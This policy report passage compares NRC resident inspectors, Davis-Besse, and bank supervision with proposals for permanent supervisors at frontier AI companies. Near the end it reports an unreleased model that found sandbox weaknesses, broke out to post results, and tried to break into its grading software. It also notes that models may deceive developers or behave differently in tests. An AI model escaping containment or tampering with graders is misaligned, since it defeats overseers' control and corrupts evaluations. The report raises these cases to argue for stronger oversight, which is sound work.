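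Christopher Hanson made a similar argument in June 2025, in one of his last votes as a commissioner. He supported the ten-year limit because moving every seven years made the jobs hard to fill (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners adopted the limit that September (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). They also opened the job to people with degrees in the physical sciences or with equivalent experience. Residents who finish a tour can now normally work from home for up to three years instead of moving at once. In June 2026 the NRC extended the ten-year limit to residents at fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity (NRC 2026).

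Even after ten years, residents normally may not return to a plant where they have served. A regional administrator can allow it after at least four years in other jobs, but must explain the decision in writing. The administrator is supposed to consider whether the plant's senior managers have changed since then.

The longer limit lets residents work beside the same people for up to ten years, which makes the other safeguards more important. As one measure of residents' objectivity, the NRC tracks whether they gain varied experience. It scored red, the lowest rating, on that measure in 2025. Aird attributes the score to the autumn government shutdown and expects it to recover in 2026.

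### The cuts of 2026

In March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. Together with changes to security inspections and some reductions made in 2025, it cuts the baseline inspection program, the minimum set of inspections every operating plant receives, by 38 percent. The table shows the plan King sent to the commissioners, in hours of direct inspection per year at a typical two-reactor site.

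| Type of inspection | Earlier hours | Planned hours | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| The plant's own problem reports, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

These hours include the work of residents and visiting specialists but exclude preparation and report writing. The new total is less than the 1,481 hours of direct work that the NRC expects from one full-time employee, so the two residents spend much of their time on uncounted work, which also includes listening to employees' concerns.

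The savings started in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks under each procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The 2026 plan merged some procedures and reduced others. For example, inspectors will examine most emergency preparedness work every two years instead of every year, and they can do one of the radiation inspections remotely.

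*Staff Requirements* (Herrera 2026) records that the commissioners changed two parts of the plan. King had wanted to end a separate team inspection of how plants handle their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team, a narrower scope and a visit every three years instead of every two. King had also proposed that the new engineering inspection take 175 hours every year, down from an average of 280. The commissioners ordered 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year, nearly 80 percent below the 280-hour average.

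The NRC still puts the overall reduction at 38 percent, as in King's plan. Doing the engineering inspection less often would cut another 117 hours a year from the planned total, but the team inspection that the commissioners kept would add some back.

A separate vote on April 3 changed security inspections. They will use about half as many resources as before, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The staff's proposal merged procedures on subjects such as access control, guard training and drug testing into two broad ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Companies will do more to design the mock attacks that test their guards, but the NRC must still approve the scenarios.

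The plan started from the assumption that every site would keep two residents, because King valued having someone there each day to observe the plant and respond quickly. Residents' own baseline work falls by 232 hours a year per site. King expected them to spend 100 to 140 of those hours helping with inspections that regional specialists used to do alone, and the rest on unexpected problems and covering for absent colleagues. The commissioners ordered new training for residents who take on specialists' work.

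### Whether plants still need the old level of inspection

King's case for the cuts rests on 25 years of safety data. The number of events each year that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Reactors make about half as many emergency shutdowns as they did in the early 2000s. Since 2015, inspectors have issued an average of about 70 percent fewer findings worse than green per year than in the previous fifteen years. Baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent over the whole period.

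The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. King's figures support this for at least one of them, the biennial team inspection of plants' problem reports, which had produced none of the 12 white findings from the previous ten years. Residents and other inspectors had made those findings during routine work or while following up particular problems. This is a good argument for spending less on large visiting teams and for keeping residents.

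The safety trends are real, but they support the cuts less than they appear to. Plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, and nobody knows how they will perform with 1,245. Inspections that find nothing may be a waste of time, or they may be why the company keeps that part of the plant in order. King conceded that the staff could not calculate how many hours a plant needs. Part of the fall in serious findings also came from changes to how the NRC rates security problems.

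In the same document, the staff warned that without large teams that study a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice the early signs of declining safety. The staff also said that residents and specialists will have fewer chances to learn from one another. One of the smaller cuts reduces the time for checking for corrosion from boric acid, which had eaten deep into the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before anyone noticed in 2002.

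The commissioners also raised the threshold for a finding, which may matter as much as the lost hours. Inspectors used to rely on general questions and examples to decide whether a problem was minor, and they did not always agree. Under the new approach, a problem normally counts as a finding only if it had an actual effect. The wrong part would lead to a finding if it stopped the emergency pump from working, but the problem would be minor if the pump lost some of its safety margin and would still have run. The head of the NRC's Midwest region formally objected to the proposal, but the agency has not published the objection.

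The new test should make inspectors more consistent, and companies must still fix minor problems. But a loss of safety margin is often the only warning before equipment fails, and the public will no longer read about many of these cases. The change will also make the cuts harder to evaluate, because fewer hours and a higher threshold will both reduce the number of findings. A drop after 2026 will therefore not show that plants have become safer. The NRC will have to rely more on emergency shutdowns, near-accidents and the few findings worse than green.

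The NRC had planned to review its earlier changes to engineering inspections after January 2027, at the end of their first four-year cycle. The commissioners replaced the program before that review and postponed the evaluation until two years after the new one starts. A broader review of the cuts is due by December 2028. One commissioner warned in 2025 that the NRC needed to consider the combined effect of its changes, and the commissioners have now ordered a study of that combined effect.

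The commissioners also told the staff that inspections could be restored if safety declined significantly. The NRC would need enough specialists in its regional offices to do this, and King expected the cuts to affect staffing there. The commissioners have asked for a plan to train regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources away from oversight. If many inspectors move to licensing or leave, finding people to do additional inspections would take much longer than ordering them.

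## Davis-Besse in 2002 and the evidence on whether on-site inspectors work

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, were repairing a cracked tube in the steel lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. The workers found a pineapple-sized hole next to it, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel. The NRC had at least one resident inspector at the plant throughout the years the hole was forming.

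GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. GAO, the NRC and the NRC's Inspector General investigated how the agency missed it.

### How the hole formed

The reactor lid weighs 80 tons and is 18 feet across. At Davis-Besse it was 6.63 inches of carbon steel, which rusts, lined on the inside with less than a third of an inch of stainless steel. Control rods enter the reactor through tubes in the lid called nozzles, which are made of a nickel alloy that resists rust but can crack after years of stress in hot water.

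Reactor water seeped through a long crack in one nozzle and onto the lid. Most of it turned to steam and left its boric acid behind. The NRC and the industry expected the acid to dry into crystals, which do little harm to steel. But enough water remained near the crack to keep some of the acid wet and concentrated. Tests had shown that such a solution could corrode as much as four inches of carbon steel a year. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated the leak from this nozzle at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin.

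NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the plant's resident inspectors learned in 2007 that consultants hired by FirstEnergy for an insurance dispute had concluded the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The consultants' conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rust that had been collecting on filters near the reactor since 1999.

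When workers found the hole, only the lining was holding back the reactor's water. The lining was not designed to do that, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to keep the fuel from melting. According to GAO, the NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months if the plant had kept running instead of shutting down on February 16, 2002. The agency cautioned that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing.

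The workers were repairing the tube because NRC headquarters had asked for nozzle inspections after another plant found cracks. Davis-Besse refueled about every two years, and after refueling in 2000 it had restarted with acid still on the lid. If it had done so again in 2002, the lid would probably have failed before the next refueling. Instead the plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

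### What the inspectors saw

Signs of a leak had been building up since 1998 inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of unknown origin | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after a valve repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times from late 1998 to May 2001 |
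| Replacing filters on the radiation monitors | Monthly | As often as daily |

Each sign had an innocent explanation. A faulty valve had caused much of the leakage, and after it was repaired, the remaining leakage was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. Cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance.

The best clue was in the filters, which began to collect a reddish-brown material in May 1999. A laboratory identified it as rust, probably from a very small steam leak. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, the resident inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. In the last, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the company would look for it during the 2000 refueling. The task force found no record that an inspector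 checked whether the company did.

When the plant shut down for that refueling, employees found red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick on the lid. A FirstEnergy official said he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs. That inspector told GAO that he did not remember it but had no reason to doubt the official, and that he would not have considered the deposits significant. The other inspector read all such reports but did not remember this one.

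The former senior resident told the NRC task force that he had known about boric acid on the lid but remembered it as white crystals. He did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. A year earlier, after acid corroded part of a valve, he had reviewed FirstEnergy's program for controlling boric acid, and he trusted the company to deal with the lid.

FirstEnergy's workers washed the reactor lid with hot water, but the equipment was removed after a day, and the lid went back on the reactor on schedule with acid still near its center. The company announced in a newsletter that the lid was clean. Its auditors praised the work without looking at the lid or the video of it. FirstEnergy had cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123 over the previous decade, and its overworked engineers did not always report problems, because whoever reported one often had to solve it.

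### Whether enough inspectors were there

The NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention than it gave similar plants. From November 1998 to October 1999, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. A regional post for a senior engineer to support the residents was empty during both the 1998 and 2000 refuelings. In 1999, when the filters began to clog with rust, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant, 44 percent fewer than the average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor sites.

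The NRC's regional office was busy with three troubled plants elsewhere and considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less closely. This was a reasonable way to divide a small staff, but it meant that the plant's good reputation reduced the scrutiny that could have shown whether the reputation was deserved.

The NRC probably missed some chances to find the leak in 1999 because of the vacancies, but they do not explain what happened in the spring of 2000, when both resident posts were filled. Another NRC inspector watched tests of a weld on the lid in the same week that the company filmed the deposits, and he did not recall seeing any acid. GAO doubted that filling every post would have been enough.

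### What the inspectors knew

None of the inspectors the NRC task force interviewed had been trained on boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. They saw rust and acid but did not know that the two together could mean a damaged lid.

Other people at the NRC did know that boric acid could corrode a reactor lid. Two plants had found serious corrosion on their lids in 1987, and the next year the agency asked companies to set up programs to control boric acid. French operators found cracked nozzles in 1991, and France then ordered much more thorough inspections. In 1993 the NRC considered whether a leaking nozzle could damage a lid and agreed with the industry that plants would notice the leak long before it became dangerous. Headquarters was therefore relying on the plants to look carefully, as the residents at Davis-Besse were relying on FirstEnergy.

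The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting companies' boric acid programs, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency canceled it for lack of use in September 2001, less than six months before workers found the hole.

Information from the plant did not reach the specialists either. The residents' supervisor noted the leak's symptoms in his daily log for about three years. He said he usually raised such matters at regional meetings, but most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about them. In February 2001 a visiting team used a list of short summaries to choose which of the company's problem reports to examine. The summary for the lid mentioned a boric acid leak but not its color or quantity, and the team did not choose that report.

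The NRC's most damaging failure was its inspectors' poor knowledge. An inspector who knew that red-brown boric acid deposits were a sign of corrosion would have had good reason to stop the restart in 2000, when the hole was smaller. More inspectors with the same training might also have missed the sign.

### The decision to let the plant keep running

In the spring of 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. All six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer turned out to have cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy wanted to delay Davis-Besse's inspection until the reactor's planned refueling at the end of March 2002.

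NRC staff concluded in September that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and they drafted an order to shut it down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down to inspect it. FirstEnergy then offered to shut the plant down by February 16 and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted, and learned later that the operator would also have other duties.

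The NRC's risk estimate multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would break off by the chance that this would damage the reactor core:

1/50 × 0.0027 = 0.000054, or about 1 in 18,500 a year

This increase roughly doubled the plant's baseline risk and was more than five times what the NRC's guidance generally allowed for a license change. NRC officials thought it acceptable because it would last only seven weeks. They put the added risk for that period at about 1 in 200,000, although scaling the annual increase to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. The suggested maximum in the agency's guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits was 1 in 2 million. GAO's consultants also said that the estimate left out corrosion of the lid and was too uncertain to be very useful. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions.

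The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, as ENR reported. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the commissioners that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly right and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle the dispute, because the NRC had not documented how it reached the decision.

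Whatever the motive, an earlier shutdown would have revealed the hole only about seven weeks sooner. It is more troubling that the risk estimate left out corrosion. The resident inspectors knew that steel was rusting somewhere in the building, and headquarters had research on how quickly acid could eat through it, but nobody combined the two pieces of information.

### What the NRC changed, and what lasted

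The NRC later acknowledged an "institutional failure" during the 2000 refueling, according to Bell's *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004). Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). By March 2004 the agency had carried out 21. It required plants to examine reactor lids more thoroughly, trained inspectors on boric acid and cracking, and told them to look for problems that had recurred over five years. GAO expected the new inspection work to add at least 200 hours per reactor each year.

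The NRC declined to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. It also rejected GAO's advice to find better ways to spot declining safety early, such as assessing how seriously a company's managers take safety.

FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid with one from a mothballed plant in Michigan. By 2010 that lid was also deteriorating faster than expected, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010). The NRC said FirstEnergy had responded properly but probably should have inspected the lid more closely before buying it.

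Some of the reforms have lasted. The NRC still tracks how many resident posts are filled, as the task force recommended. But the 2026 cuts to inspections, including boric acid checks, reverse others. The task force criticized a gap of two and a half years between inspections of how Davis-Besse handled its own problems, and the normal interval is now longer than that. The threshold for findings is also higher, so an inspector who saw unexplained rust today might have trouble getting it into a public report.

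### How much safety a resident adds

Resident inspectors catch problems. In December 1998, workers at Davis-Besse were about to deal with a leaking valve without removing its insulation. An NRC inspector questioned this, and when the workers took the insulation off, they found a second leak running three-quarters of the way around a joint. The inspection report praised the company's work on the leak, but its summary did not mention that the inspector had prompted the discovery. Official records may credit only the company for fixes that a resident prompted, which makes residents' work easy to undervalue.

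These cases cannot show how many accidents residents prevent, and comparing plants by inspection hours would be misleading. The NRC sends more inspectors to plants it is already worried about, so heavily inspected plants could look less safe even if inspection helped. Residents also inspect more at some plants than at others. Among four sites the NRC task force compared, residents at one entered the containment building 16 times during a single refueling, while those at another entered only four times in a whole year. The Davis-Besse residents entered seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 refuelings.

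The end of the N+1 policy in 1999 is a better test, because sites with several reactors lost a resident inspector while single-reactor sites did not. A researcher could compare how emergency shutdowns and equipment failures changed in each group over the following years. The result would show the value of an additional resident, though not of the first.

Davis-Besse also provides evidence for and against rotating staff. The senior resident trusted the company's acid program partly because he had reviewed it himself, and a newcomer might have been more suspicious. But nine project managers handled the plant's licensing at headquarters between 1990 and 2001, and only one of those the task force interviewed remembered discussing the leak. A regulator that rotates its staff therefore needs a good written record of unsolved problems, so that a new inspector does not have to rediscover them.

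### What on-site staff need from the rest of the agency

A monitoring system at an AI company could keep raising the same alert about a model while engineers keep silencing it because it interrupts their work, much as the filters at Davis-Besse kept clogging. An on-site supervisor would be well placed to notice this, but would also need to know whether the alert mattered. The NRC had that answer in its files for Davis-Besse, but nobody may know it yet for a frontier model, so the supervisor needs quick access to specialists who can investigate.

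The AI regulator should keep a list of unexplained warning signs at each company and leave every entry open until someone outside the company has checked the explanation. It should also compare the lists across companies, since cracks at Oconee finally led to the discovery of the damage at Davis-Besse. Companies with good reputations should get some thorough inspections at random.

Congress would also have to decide how much evidence an AI regulator needs before it can halt a model's training or release. At Davis-Besse, the NRC thought it needed proof that only a shutdown could provide. A law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to pause, or to let inspectors run the missing test, whenever they could not explain a warning sign that the regulator had listed in advance.

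## Proposals to place permanent supervisors in AI companies

Some people who want to copy the resident inspector program for AI care more about the supervision that comes with an on-site office than about the office itself. The government would have a standing right to see a company's records, officials would have discretion to act on what they found, and the same staff would follow one company all year. Supporters call this dedicated continuous supervision. Large banks are already supervised this way, and they may be a better comparison for AI companies than nuclear plants are.

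### The case for supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues in detail for supervising these companies. Under supervision, as he defines it, officials can obtain private information from a company and use their own judgment about how to act on it. He is wary of giving officials so much power, and thinks governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve their goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

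In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company accepted supervision. The company would send supervisors regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview employees at any level and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

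The NRC's resident inspectors have much less discretion, since the agency sorts their findings by published rules. Wills wants AI supervisors to have more discretion because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to stay useful. He adds that companies have a reason to be open with supervisors who can be more lenient with those that cooperate. The drawback is that a company cannot always tell what it must do to comply, and an official may treat two companies differently for no good reason.

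Other supporters argue that supervision should be continuous because a company can learn to satisfy a fixed report or a scheduled test without becoming safer. That is harder to do when supervisors can ask for anything at any time. The most dangerous moments may also fall between releases, for example while a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one. Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could do great damage and there are few companies to watch. The United States has perhaps three to six companies at the AI frontier.

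Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have accepted ways to measure risk, which AI supervisors would lack. Engineers estimate the yearly chance of damage to a reactor core, and banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. Supporters reply that the lack of a measure for AI is a reason to prefer flexible supervision to detailed rules. That is true for gathering information, but a supervisor who wanted to stop a release would still have no agreed standard to cite. The NRC hesitated over Davis-Besse for a similar reason.

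### Banks as the closer comparison

Supporters of AI supervision expect AI companies to be more like banks than nuclear plants, so they treat placing supervisors on site as optional. An inspector has to be at a nuclear plant because its safety depends on pipes, valves and the people in the control room. A bank's main risks are in its records and its managers' decisions, which supervisors can examine from elsewhere.

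In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask them how they checked that a risky decision was sound.

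The teams mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks well. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's explanation seems incomplete. An AI supervisor could likewise start by reviewing how a developer tests its models, and repeat a test itself if the result looked odd.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, uses even more people. In March 2018, it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Some teams work in the OCC's offices and others inside the banks. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

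| Supervisor | Staff per company or site |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, eight largest bank holding companies, 2014 | 15 to 20 |
| OCC, 20 large banks, 2018 | 36 on average |
| NRC resident inspectors, site with one or two reactors | 2 |
| All NRC posts for overseeing operating reactors, 2026 budget | About 9 |

Two inspectors stationed at OpenAI would be a much smaller operation than bank supervision. At the NRC's average cost per post, a team of 15 to 20 would cost between $5.2 million and $6.9 million a year.

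### What bank supervisors missed

Large teams of bank examiners did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. GAO lists weak federal supervision of large banks among the crisis's many causes. Examiners had studied banks one at a time and paid too little attention to how trouble at one could spread to others. The Federal Reserve later added stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe shock, and more "horizontal" examinations, which look at the same subject in several banks at once. An AI regulator should do horizontal examinations from the start, because developers may share a weakness that none of them has noticed.

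Supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not understood how serious the problems were and had been too slow to make the bank fix them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019) had already found that examiners generally followed their agencies' policies, but that the procedures for escalating their concerns were incomplete. An AI supervisor would need a deadline for each serious finding, with a penalty or a pause if the company missed it.

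Bank supervision is also shrinking. In late 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Bank supervisors, like the NRC's inspectors, can lose colleagues for reasons unrelated to their workload.

The greatest danger of close supervision is regulatory capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the companies it oversees. Bank examiners may hope for a job at the bank they supervise, or may come to see things as its managers do after years of meetings. Much of their work is confidential, so outsiders have little chance of noticing capture.

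GAO found that the OCC had made capture hard to detect. Its teams did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager had softened an examiner's finding, an investigator might have found no record of the change. The OCC required the examiner in charge of a large bank to move to another bank every five years. Other team leaders had to rotate only every ten years, and they could do so by switching to a different subject at the same bank.

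GAO closely reviewed only three examinations and interviewed 69 employees, so it showed that the safeguards were weak but not that banks had captured anyone. The OCC agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five. GAO's 2017 report on the Federal Reserve, *Large Bank Supervision*, had made six more. A third bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, let managers who oversaw large banks stay with the same bank for years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*.

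The OCC once planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices altogether. Joseph Otting dropped the plan when he headed the agency, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The move would have reduced examiners' casual contact with bank employees but would not have changed who might hire them later.

Regulatory capture could be worse in AI because the companies pay so much more than the government. Because an examiner would have only a handful of companies to rotate among, rotation would help less than it does in banking or at the NRC, which now lets inspectors spend up to ten years at one plant. A ban on joining a developer for some years after leaving the agency would help, but it would also deter engineers who expect to return to industry. Keeping better records would have fewer drawbacks. The regulator could keep every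 draft, write down the reasons for each important decision and let junior staff record their disagreement.

### What an AI supervisor would watch

The table matches parts of a nuclear inspector's work to what a supervisor would watch at an AI company. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| At a nuclear plant | At an AI company | Where the match breaks |
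|---|---|---|
| Operators at work and their logbook | Internal use of unreleased models | Many copies of a model can work at once, far too fast for anyone to read along |
| Repairs and changes to equipment | Training runs | Nobody knows exactly what a run will produce until it is well under way |
| Test results compared with set limits | Safety-test records | There are few agreed limits, and a model may behave differently in a test |
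| The plant's problem reports | Incident logs | A model may hide what it did from the developer |
| Guards, gates and access controls | Security of model weights | A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place |

A permanent supervisor would add most by overseeing how AI companies use their models internally. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described trouble with an unreleased model it was testing internally. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One was to use GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result. In another case it tried to break into the software that graded its work to look at other models'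 answers.

OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new safeguards. A regulator that only tested models shortly before release would not have been involved, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish. A supervisor could have asked how long the company took to notice, whether other models had done the same, and what evidence showed that the new safeguards worked before OpenAI started using the model again.

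The supervisor could also monitor training runs, mainly to follow the decisions the company makes about them. For example, engineers might see a worrying test result halfway through a run and have to decide whether to continue. The supervisor could read the result the same week and ask who made the decision and why. The supervisor would rarely need to see the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

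A regulator would learn less from incident reports than from a permanent supervisor, because the company decides what counts as an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the legal definition may be part of the reason. A supervisor who could read the company's internal log would see the incident whether or not it met the definition.

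#### Access when there is nothing to walk around

An AI company would control almost everything a permanent supervisor could see, which is the biggest difference from a nuclear plant. A resident inspector at Davis-Besse could have looked directly at the rust on the reactor lid, without relying on a summary from FirstEnergy. At an AI company, the same kind of evidence would be in a database, and the supervisor would depend on the company for access and often for an explanation of the data. Banks have this problem too, because although their employees must use company systems for work messages so that supervisors can read them later, they can still talk in person without leaving a record.

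By law, resident inspectors have the same physical access to a nuclear plant as its employees. A similar law could let supervisors at an AI company read the same records as its safety staff, without requesting each file. They could take random samples of a model's activity, with customers' names removed, and check them against separate records, such as how much computing power each project used. To hide something, the company would have to falsify several records that its own engineers relied on.

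Wider access increases the risk of leaks. Wills warns that hackers could target supervisors, and insiders can leak as well. American Banker reported that a former Goldman Sachs employee admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Stolen model weights could do far more damage than such documents, and the theft would be irreversible.

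For that reason supervisors should not hold their own copies of the weights. They should examine the weights on the company's premises, which is the best argument for giving supervisors an office there. However, a company that hosts the tests might record them and train its next model to pass. The regulator could avoid this by running the tests on its own locked computers inside the company's secure facility, so that the weights would stay in the building and the company would not see the tests.

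An on-site office would also make it easier for employees to raise concerns, as it does at nuclear plants. An engineer at an AI company who would never write to an agency in Washington might tell someone they know down the hall about a skipped test. Two or three people in the building would probably be enough for this, while the rest of the team read the same records from the regulator's own offices.

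The resident inspector program therefore transfers only partly to AI. Guaranteed access and long familiarity with one company would be as useful as they are at a nuclear plant. An inspector's daily walk around the site would reveal little, so the regulator would instead need people and software that can search logs.

### Standing teams and private verifiers

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for a dedicated oversight team modeled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervision teams. The team would oversee companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The rules would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

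ARI proposes separating the team that examines a company from the specialists who test its models. The specialists can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, and the examiners can discover that the company never ran a test it had promised. ARI would also rotate the government teams and limit their members' ability to take jobs at the companies they examine.

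Each company would also file a confidential quarterly report on how far it had automated its own AI research. The report would include the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own, and the share of those systems' output that a person had checked. The company would have to report any major change within four business days. Automation is a sensible subject for these reports because a company that hands its research to AI may speed up just as its employees lose track of what the systems are doing.

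ARI also published a fictional account of a year at a company called Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 examiners are stationed. They read test results, reports from staff who try to break the model's safeguards, and records of who raised which concern with whom. They do not approve research plans or sit in on product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice and ask why when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two.

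In the story, the examiners make their own estimate of how much research the company has automated and compare it with the company's filing. That would be a good check if they worked from raw records. If they relied on summaries from the managers who prepared the filing, the two numbers could match even if both were wrong.

The story also suggests how a supervisor could stop a model when there is no accepted measure of risk. Government testers find that a new model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown, which puts it over a threshold in the company's published safety plan. The plan requires the company to halt internal use until it adds safeguards. This works only if the thresholds are strict enough, so ARI would have the government set minimum standards for the plans.

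With Unicorn, the scheme covers twelve companies, so teams of this size would require 120 to 144 examiners in all, not counting the people who test models. ARI would recruit them under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. People who have investigated accidents, audited banks or run computer security could judge whether a company follows its own procedures, even if they have never trained a frontier model. But each team would need at least a few people who understand how models fail, or it could miss a warning sign, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did.

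The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety practices on an ongoing basis. The requirement would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*).

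The verifier would have access to employees, computer systems and unedited records, and it would cover internal use of models. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. Developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

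The verifier's access would be nearly as broad as a resident inspector's, but the bill does not station any government employees at a company. Developers could impose reasonable security rules on the verifier, which would have to report any important limits on what it saw. This requirement is useful when a company controls the evidence, because the government would at least be told in writing if the company refused to share it.

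The bill's weak point is that the developer chooses the verifier. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry and could lose their licenses for missing a serious problem. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so a verifier that wanted to keep a large client would risk less by being lenient. ARI would also allow private verifiers eventually, but it would route their fees through a government fund, have the government choose some of them, and reduce their legal protection as they took over more of the work. It would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of verifiers yet.

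### Hassabis's industry-funded body and the replies to it

Demis Hassabis wanted to move faster than Congress usually does. He hoped his proposed standards body would be working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away.

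The leading AI companies would pay for the body, and independent experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board. It would test models for dangerous abilities, with help from government laboratories on national security. Once the tests were shown to work, they could become a condition for distributing a model in the United States. Kahn reported that Sam Altman called the plan thoughtful and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. The White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA.

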